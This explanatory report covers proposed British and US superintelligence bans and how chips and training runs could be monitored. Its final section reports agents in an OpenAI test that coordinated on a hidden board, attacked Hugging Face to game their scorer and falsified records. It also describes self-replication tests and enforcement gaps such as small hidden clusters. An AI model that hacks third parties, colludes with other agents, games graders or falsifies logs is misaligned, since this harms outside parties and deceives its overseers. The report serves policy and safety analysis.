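The law often punishes people for taking a risk, even if no harm results. Dangerous driving is a crime even when nobody crashes. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses if researchers could reasonably expect the work to make a virus more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause applied before any such virus had been made. The British bill similarly covers risk. It forbids people to develop a superintelligence intentionally, and also makes it an offence to act with "reckless disregard" of the risk of developing one. Prosecutors would have to show that the risk was substantial, and that a reasonable person with the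 same knowledge, expertise and resources would have given it more thought or stopped.

This deals with the problem of hindsight better than with the problem of vagueness. Jurors know from experience that driving at 100 miles an hour through a town is dangerous. They have no such experience of training runs, and the experts they would hear from disagree about how near any model is to superintelligence. Developers who could go to prison need a more definite standard. Vague wording does less harm in a law that only sets out what officials must study. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of 2025, has a similar description of superintelligence, covering systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, but there it defines what an evaluation programme must assess, according to LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*.

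### Counting the computation

A compute threshold is much more definite because a developer can estimate how many operations a run will take before it begins, and so knows whether it will exceed the threshold.

The US bill uses a training-compute threshold for its temporary ban. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently but only pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan reports that the bill's official summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights reaches that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below it. The largest runs of 2025 probably used ten times as many operations, so the pause would stop the leading companies from training another model at the scale they already use. It would not affect smaller models, and Casar told reporters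 that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition depends on whether anyone has solved the alignment problem. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and approving lenient rules. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that developers would also have to submit plans before they began and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The 10²⁵ threshold would then serve more as the point where developers need approval than as a ban.

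The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. An inefficient training run may pass the threshold and produce a mediocre model, while a team with better algorithms may produce a more dangerous one with less compute. A rule that applied to each run separately would also miss some modified models. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴ of further training, the total passes a threshold of 10²⁵, but neither run does so alone. Developers can also modify a finished model by giving it better tools, which may take no training compute.

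ControlAI's draft contains no such number. The home secretary would have to list compute as a "precursor resource", and suppliers designated by the home secretary would then keep a register of who received it, how much, and for what purpose. A large training run would attract attention but would not in itself be a crime.

### Forbidding the steps on the way

The British draft relies mainly on four "precursor skills" that an AI system might have: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", which includes cases where people merely carry out the system's directions. The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions against any "material improvement" in these skills, such as filtering the training data and making sure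 training does not reward the behaviour. An improvement is material if an expert would call it a meaningful increase.

These skills appear earlier than superintelligence and are easier to test for, but they also appear in useful products. Suppose a company trains an agent to run an online shop by itself. As the agent gets better at earning money that it can spend on servers and contractors, it acquires what the draft calls "financial resource acquisition capability". Anyone who sets out to produce a material improvement in that skill counts as facilitating the development of a superintelligence and faces up to life imprisonment. The same problem arises in programming, because a model that gets better at repairing software tends to get better at finding ways to break into it. The draft therefore requires that the precautions also cover abilities likely to carry over into a precursor skill.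 A strict home secretary could use that clause to stop most progress in general-purpose AI. Many supporters might welcome this, but it would be a far wider ban than the bill's title suggests.

The draft also prohibits "accelerants", meaning research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. It names one, automated AI research and development, and this is the most direct attempt in either bill to prevent recursive self-improvement. The ban covers AI systems that generate hypotheses, design training methods or run whole research projects with "material autonomy", and it extends to designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it helps to determine the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company might therefore stay within the law by having an employee approve every stage. The draft disregards "nominal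 or perfunctory" human involvement when it deals with precursor skills, but its definition of material autonomy has no equivalent words. A court might well read "approved" strictly, but Parliament would do better to close the gap.

Roll Call reports that the US bill would ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. Using the bill's list to guide inspectors would be uncontroversial, but banning every system with a listed trait could outlaw products that people now use. Pinsent Masons mentions recent disclosures by AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute, one of which concerned an AI tool that used deception to reach its objective.

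Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues against the bill mainly on the ground that AI already in use has the banned traits by the sponsors' own account. The sponsors' press release of 3 September gives this criticism some support, because it lists systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those to ban and also describes AI systems that had recently escaped human control. The criticism is a good reason to define each trait by degree, since almost any language model can deceive someone about something. It is a weaker objection to precursor rules in general, because a ban that has to take effect before anyone builds a superintelligence must restrict systems that are not superintelligent, and some of those will already exist.

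A drafter could combine the three methods. The capability definition would state the purpose of the law, a compute threshold would determine which developers need permission, and tests for precursor skills would identify dangerous models below the threshold. Both bills do some of this, though the US bill has the clearer trigger and the British draft describes more carefully what to look for.

### Who would be liable

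Both bills are aimed at people and companies, as the timing reply requires. The maximum penalties for developing a superintelligence are:

| | British bill (ControlAI's draft) | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Companies | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines if the offence continues | The "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution |
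| The system | Forfeiture, then destruction by court order | Destruction under the new department's supervision |

Sanders and Casar's summary compares the US penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They would apply to attempts to evade the pause as well as the permanent ban. Fortune confirms that the bill as introduced allows sentences of up to 20 years in some cases.

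British fines would be much heavier for an established company than for a new one. A firm with a turnover of £100 billion could face a fine of £10 billion. Unless it kept offending, a start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could face a fine of only £18 million, much less than the cost of a frontier training run. The main deterrent for such a company would have to be the threat of prison for its directors.

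The draft treats anyone wholly or partly responsible for another person's offence as having committed it too. This would apply to managers who failed to notice what was happening in their own company. They would have a defence only if they could show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An executive who never asked what the company's agents were doing would not meet the last condition.

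Developers might also create a superintelligence by accident. A researcher who discovers one on the company's servers, and could go to prison for life because of it, has a strong reason to say nothing. The draft would give the government six months to set up a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution did not deter people from reporting accidents. Only those who had taken prescribed precautions could benefit. That condition is a reasonable way to reward care, but it leaves careless developers, who are the most likely to have such an accident, with a reason to hide it.

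A court judging whether someone was reckless would also consider any extra precautions they took, but not precautions meant to manage a superintelligence once it existed, so a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its containment was excellent. The draft in effect builds the evasion argument's pessimism about control into its test for recklessness.

It would bind the Crown, so a government laboratory could not build a superintelligence either. But it would not cover work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, for which the government would have to seek an international agreement. The US bill would also make a worldwide ban a goal of foreign policy, pursued through treaties, allies and export controls.

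### How politicians and critics received the bills

Neither bill has become law. According to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, Sobel introduced the British one on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law, and its second reading was set for 13 November. Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The politicians who wrote in support to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, came from several parties and included 15 former ministers. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The government's opposition matters more than the number of signatories because the government controls much of parliament's time.

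The US bill did not yet have a number when Roll Call reported on it on 23 September. Fortune reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thought the present course would most likely lead to existential catastrophe.

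Some of the criticism came from people who also worry about advanced AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had objected as soon as the sponsors announced the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and supports a federal AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban that the United States imposes only on itself. A ban can act before a superintelligence exists, but that does not answer his objection, because an American law would not bind developers in China.

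### What destroying a superintelligence could achieve

The US sponsors want their new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. But the department would need to destroy a superintelligence only if someone had already broken the ban by building one. The evasion argument would then fully apply, because a system that could defeat its overseers would act before officials could delete it.

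The power would be more useful against systems that only just meet the definition. Because the US bill sets a much lower bar than Bostrom does, the department might have to deal with a model that beats people at most tasks but cannot get out of the building it runs in. If the company cooperated, the department could easily delete that model, or a more capable one not yet connected to anything. But once a model has had access to the internet, the department could never be quite sure it had found every copy.

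Speed matters too, because in the British draft destruction follows a conviction, which could take years. In an emergency, the home secretary could order a developer to stop immediately for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. The government would also have to prepare plans in case someone builds a superintelligence, covering the armed forces and the continuity of government, and rehearse them every six months. These powers would be most useful while a precursor was approaching a dangerous level and its operators could still turn it off.

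People would still know how to produce the weights after deleting them. The British draft tries to deal with this by adding source code, training data, technical documents and research records to the list of things to destroy. But the researchers would still remember the main ideas, and a second attempt might be cheaper than the first.

Removing a dangerous capability from a model would be harder to confirm than deleting the whole model. Engineers would have to train the model further until it stopped showing the capability in tests, but a model that detected the tests might pass them and still have the capability.

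The threat of destroying the system could do more good before anyone builds it, because it lowers a company's expected gain. Take the hypothetical company that went ahead with a forbidden training run because the $20 billion gain outweighed an expected penalty of $15 billion. The company thought it had a 30% chance of being convicted. If a conviction also meant losing the system before it had earned anything, the expected gain would fall to 0.7 × $20 billion = $14 billion, which is below the expected penalty, and the company would comply.

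That calculation assumes that the authorities could still punish the company after it had succeeded. A developer who expected the finished system to fend them off would see almost no chance of dissolution or prison. The expected power of a system that does not exist yet could therefore weaken a ban today. Penalties would do little to deter such a developer, so the authorities would have to prevent or interrupt the training run.

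## Enforcing a ban through developers, chips and data centres

Authorities have to find a training run before they can interrupt it. The chips, electricity and staff it needs are harder to hide than the program itself, and supporters of a ban argue that governments can trace and regulate all three. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost.

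### Where AI chips come from

Very few companies can make an AI chip. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them but relies on TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates around 90% of the advanced processors inside AI chips. TSMC prints the finest parts of the circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy, and almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Other plants then package the processor with its memory, test it and build it into a server. These market shares are for 2025 (Scher and colleagues), but a rival to TSMC or ASML would take many years to build.

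A regulator could count AI chips as they leave the factory. Scher and colleagues, who think most AI chips come from only two or three TSMC plants, want inspectors to follow each chip from fabrication until it is installed in a registered data centre. This would barely affect makers of phones and laptops, because an AI chip's large memory and matrix-multiplication circuits make it easy to tell from other chips made in the same factories. The main complication is China, whose growing domestic supply chain already makes some notable AI chips, so inspectors would need access there too.

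The most important chip factories are also in Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for working around this. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

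Monitoring chip factories does not cover the chips that companies have already sold. Some proposals accept this gap because they expect new chips to far outnumber old ones soon. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. A thousand unregistered H100s can train the same model whether the rest of the world has a million chips or a hundred million.

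Large data centres can be detected by their electricity use. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs a substation and heavy transmission lines, and it gives off enough waste heat to show up in thermal images taken from above. The best hiding place would be a plant that already has a reason to use that much power. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters and desalination plants in person.

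The experts who develop leading AI models are few enough for a government to know most of them by name. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 (470 people) and Google's Gemini 1.5 (1,135), and got 2,708. Because some companies publish no such lists, Scher and colleagues estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous budget to develop a frontier model. A government could interview such people, notice when several leave their jobs at once, and protect any who report a violation.

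That estimate covers the people who push the frontier forward. Many more could presumably repeat a published method, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Tracking researchers would work better against a project that needs new ideas than against one that has enough chips and uses a published method.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

How visible a run is depends mostly on the number of chips. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training uses 40% of this because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. In a day, one chip then does

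0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the daily figure per chip gives about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips running for 29 days or 100 chips for 290 days. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. The lower threshold is about 290 chip-days, or 16 chips running for 18 days.

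The table shows how many chips it would take to finish training runs of different sizes in 29 days. The last column is based on Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard it is to find a cluster of each size.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Chips | Power for the chips alone | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | The draft agreement's monitored threshold | 10 | 7 kilowatts | Quite difficult |
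| 10²³ | Its limit on further training of older models | 100 | 70 kilowatts | Starting to become difficult |
| 10²⁴ | Its ban on training | 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| 10²⁵ | The pause in the US bill | 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably easy |
| 10²⁶ | The largest runs of 2025 | 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Easy |

Frontier companies could not hide training runs on their current scale. Their largest runs of 2025 used about a hundred times as much compute as the draft would allow. They rarely publish figures for their newest models, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 145,000 H100s running for 100 days. Fewer chips would be needed in practice because newer ones are faster, but the data centres would still be visible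 in satellite images.

A run that only just breaks the draft's ban would be much harder to detect. Satellites would be of little use, because a thousand H100s use about as much electricity as several hundred American homes, and a factory or a hospital might use the same amount. But the chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16, and very few buyers spend that much on AI chips without leaving a record. Investigators could compare manufacturers' and distributors' sales records with the register of declared clusters, and interview the electricians and cooling engineers who fit out data centres.

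A developer can make a cluster less conspicuous by using fewer chips, but must then keep the secret for longer. The forbidden run takes more than nine months with 100 chips, which fit in a few server racks, and about five years with 16. During that time an employee may talk, or a part may break that only a licensed dealer can replace. Scher and colleagues use assumptions less favourable to enforcement, in which the chips work with less precise numbers and waste less time, so each performs 2.5 times as many operations. Sixteen chips then pass 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, which is still a long time to spend training a model that would have been slightly behind the frontier in 2025.

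### What the draft agreement would require

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed plan so far for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. They released a draft in November 2025, and it was published in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026. Under the plan, a technical body within the coalition led by the United States and China would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose rule changes. The plan's numbers are the researchers' best guesses, which they expect negotiators to revise.

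Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, except for exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to hand over their code, give officials supervised access to their training data, and estimate the compute before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that it used only methods from an approved list, so that a developer could not try a secret new technique. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a halt if its abilities looked worrying. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission.

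The ban is deliberately strict. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the draft allows. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training. They therefore chose an amount of compute at which they did not expect dangerous models, with some margin in case algorithms improve.

Models that already exist need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit and had published the weights of many of them. No treaty could stop people from running the published models. The draft instead forbids using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, so that people could keep using it but could not greatly improve it by training.

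#### Registering the chips

The rules on hardware apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Few hobbyists own that much equipment. Newer, faster chips reach the limit in smaller numbers, and one of Nvidia's large GB200 servers exceeds it alone. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each also exceed it if they are in the same building. Moving one across the street would not exempt them if a fast enough connection joined it to the others, or if all three worked on the same task. A separate limit on total memory is meant to make it harder to spread training over many small sites.

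Each country would have to register these clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type and number of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It would also have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction, so that nobody could declare chips faulty and then repair them elsewhere.

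Private owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and go on running existing AI services under supervision. A university department with 30 chips would probably have to move them into a bigger facility and use them over the internet, as many researchers already do with rented chips.

An appendix to the draft has a different timetable, in which inspectors deal with the largest clusters first. Set beside the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run, on Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, the dates have a clear logic:

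| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to pass 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors would reach each cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run that began on the first day, leaving very little time to stop the run, and none if the developer started early. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster, including the small ones that would take two years according to the appendix. The two-year estimate for small clusters is more believable. Governments could gain some time by starting the search before the agreement took effect, as Scher and colleagues recommend.

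#### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with a finished one, which is called inference and is allowed under the draft. Inspectors could live near the site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use, heat and network traffic. They could also ask the operator to declare what each group of chips did, then repeat a sample of the work themselves. If an operator claims a server spent an hour answering questions with a particular model, inspectors can give the same model the same questions on a machine they trust. If the answers differ, the server may have been doing something else.

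A simpler method is for inspectors to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the training methods of 2025, chips training a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights constantly, while chips only running a model exchange much less. Slow connections therefore let the operator serve customers but make it hard to train a large model. If none of these methods gives enough confidence, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off.

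Permanent inspectors would be a burden on data centres, but other industries already have them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors on site.

For suspected secret sites, the draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. Each country would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year. But the United States and China would both have to agree to every inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. This is a serious weakness if the two do not trust each other.

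#### Penalties

The draft lets each country set its own prison terms and fines, provided they are proportionate and severe enough to deter. It also defines any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to create a superintelligence. A court would need to establish how many operations the developer used and whether it had permission, but not what it knew or intended. This offence would be much easier to prove than the recklessness offence in the British bill, though it would also apply to a developer who broke the limit by mistake and had no interest in superintelligence.

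Governments that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, demands to give up hardware, and sanctions. As a last resort, other countries could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. Scher and colleagues say this openly because they think the threat must be credible to deter anyone.

In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues still conclude that the plan would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today", but that advances in AI could weaken it. They add that the political will does not exist. The technical claim is convincing for training runs near the size of today's largest, but less so for clusters of a few hundred chips, where they admit that detection is uncertain. These small clusters are the ones that will matter if algorithms keep improving.

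### What governments could use in late 2026

Almost none of this machinery exists yet. Location checks are the most developed, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking Nvidia's chips to China. The method that has attracted the most interest relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner. Using several servers in different places can narrow the location down.

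CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University, judges these signals, backed up by physical inspections, to be the most robust and feasible way of checking locations. It also warns that such systems have significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention. A chip that its owner has disconnected sends no signal, although inspectors would at least know where to look. An owner who managed to extract the secret key could reply from somewhere else.

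The chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, but other evidence supports him. Engineers have demonstrated timing-based checks on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), and Google reportedly uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking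 tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. It is clearly possible to work out which country a chip is in when its owner cooperates, but nobody has shown that the checks would still work if a determined government had the chip and tried to defeat them.

The Chip Security Act, which would require such checks, was close to becoming law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. A location signal would qualify, but so would on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects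 that the bill calls these audits "periodic" and does not require surprise visits, so an owner who knew the date of an audit could move the evidence first.

The Act's larger limitation for enforcing a ban is that it covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would not help anyone find an undeclared cluster in Texas. It also would not show what a chip is doing. An early draft left more intrusive monitoring for a later study and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require owners of advanced chips to have a licence to operate them, and the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. That would be far more useful for a ban, because a regulator could refuse or withdraw the licence.

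Built-in controls bring their own risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Remote shutdown is a greater concern, because anyone who stole the controls could turn off data centres around the world.

Hardware that could reliably report how it is being used is further away. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms able to withstand a capable state. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Makers would then have to build the mechanisms into new chips or retrofit old ones. A ban that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely on people in data centres or on switching chips off.

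Existing reporting rules are patchy. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety plans for models above 10²⁶ operations and to report serious incidents. These rules show that companies can count their operations and report them to a regulator. But none lets the regulator refuse permission for a training run, and their thresholds are ten to a hundred times higher than the one in the draft agreement's ban.

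People who rent chips are even harder for the authorities to detect. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that US export controls cover the sale of advanced chips but leave a gap for customers who use them remotely through a cloud company. The bill it describes would allow cloud companies to report suspicious customers but not require them to. Voluntary reporting would be too weak to enforce a ban, but cloud companies could monitor customers well if the law required it, because they know who is paying and how many chips each customer uses, and they can cut off a customer's access in seconds.

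Informants may be the cheapest source of information. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Lawmakers could also reward people who report undeclared clusters and forbidden training runs. Scher and colleagues would add asylum for informants and their families, who might otherwise have to stay in the country the informant had exposed.

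### When capability comes after the main training run

Compute thresholds work best if most of a model's ability comes from one very large training run. Since late 2024, developers have gained a good deal of ability from later training stages, in which practice on problems can greatly improve a model's reasoning with a modest amount of compute. They have also improved results without further training by letting finished models reason for longer or attempt a problem many times.

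DeepSeek's models show how much the later stages of training matter. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The company then trained V3 further to reason to make DeepSeek-R1, for a total of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The extra training took a fraction of the compute needed for V3, but it turned an ordinary chatbot into one of the best reasoning models of early 2025.

The draft's lower limit for further training would have caught this case, because the extra stage used several times 10²³ operations. A developer might divide the work into smaller runs, but each run above 10²² would need approval, and inspectors would notice repeated requests for the same model. Small clusters are the weak point because, on Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, 16 unregistered chips could do 10²³ operations in about ten weeks. They say the limit on unmonitored clusters might have to fall to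 eight chips, which would double the time needed but also make it twice as hard to find everyone who has to register.

The slow cables are also less useful against this kind of training, because only the updates to the weights need fast connections. While the model practises, most of the chips are running it to produce attempts at problems. This looks like ordinary inference, so inspectors would have to check where the answers go as well as how much traffic there is. The law should count the operations spent on these attempts as part of the training.

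Inference alone is harder still to regulate. A model with 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations, two per weight, to write one token. Even at a tenth of its top speed, an H100 could write 500 tokens a second. A thousand H100s could run 10,000 copies of the model, each writing much faster than a person can read. The same chips could have trained a forbidden model in a month, but using them to run 10,000 copies of a permitted one doesn't break any limit on training, because the weights never change.

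Scher and colleagues propose two ways to watch for this. The technical body would keep testing permitted models, including with new prompting methods that might bring out more of their capabilities, and could lower the thresholds if the results were worrying. Inspectors could also monitor inference. AI companies already screen conversations for people seeking help with biological weapons, and could in principle screen for forbidden AI research in the same way. Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring would stay reliable as models improved, and it would require reading a great deal of other people's work.

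Their main answer is to start the ban before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference. The draft's permissive rules on inference depend on that judgement, which is now out of date because agents do some of the research at the leading companies. A ban that began now would need rules on what the best existing models may work on and officials in the data centres to enforce them, but those officials could not stop someone from running an open-weight model on a few privately owned chips.

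## Whether existing AI systems could undermine a ban

A ban on superintelligence could fail if existing AI systems, including open-weight models on private chips, are capable enough to help create a stronger system. The timing reply, that a superintelligence cannot evade a ban before it exists, does not cover this risk.

Existing AI systems might undermine a ban in four ways. First, people breaking the ban could use AI to speed up their research. This speed-up is well documented, at least inside the leading companies. Second, AI could persuade officials and voters not to pass or keep a ban. Experiments have measured how far AI can shift political opinions, but not whether it can defeat a law. Third, agents could escape their owners' control and keep themselves running. Agents have defied their operators for days, but only while running on their operators' computers. Fourth, agents that had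 escaped could train a more capable successor. This is still conjecture, since nobody has seen agents train a successor on their own initiative.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case of agents acting against their operators' wishes is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices working with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

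In an OpenAI cybersecurity test, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for others. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. They divided up the work, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

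The agents were trying to get a passing score. The investigators think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". At least one refused. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out.

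Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help the other agents. Others tried to recruit agents that had little of their budget left. This behavior fits Omohundro's view that survival is only a means to a goal. It may be worse than self-preservation for anyone enforcing a ban, because shutting down one agent achieves little if a few hundred others carry on with its work.

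The agents also made small false entries in the record of their actions, in roughly 7% of the transcripts, to fool the scorer rather than the staff. Even so, inspectors checking a data centre's activity would be unwise to rely on logs that the agents inside it can access.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and suggests it may be the last one. A sceptic can answer that so much determined cheating is less surprising given that OpenAI had assigned impossible hacking tasks to an unusually persistent internal model and left it a way to communicate. The agents also never found the general-purpose cheat they were looking for. Activity dropped sharply when a large batch of runs ended on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and Hugging Face cut off access the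 next day.

The sceptic is right that the agents were dependent on OpenAI. They ran on its computers and stopped when their runs stopped. But the investigation's agreed scope excluded whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, as well as much of the wider episode. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so some of their counts are rough.

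### Whether agents could survive on their own

An AI agent that keeps running after its owner decides to switch it off has to run on other machines. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) called the ability to do this "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent has this ability to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power with it, install its own weights on new machines, and try something else when a plan fails. The definition doesn't require the agent to steal its own weights, because a person might leak them. The researchers tested four simple agents, built on models of the time such as GPT-4, on 12 tasks related to this ability, and the agents completed only the easiest.

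Later tests have taken two approaches. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention*, asked agents to copy themselves from start to finish in a simplified setting, and 11 of 32 systems succeeded. *RepliBench*, by Black and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AI Security Institute, splits the problem into 20 families of tasks that cover getting resources, obtaining weights, installing copies and staying in operation. Given ten attempts, the best model tested had a better than even chance of success in 15 families, and in nine when only the hardest versions were used. It could rent servers but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

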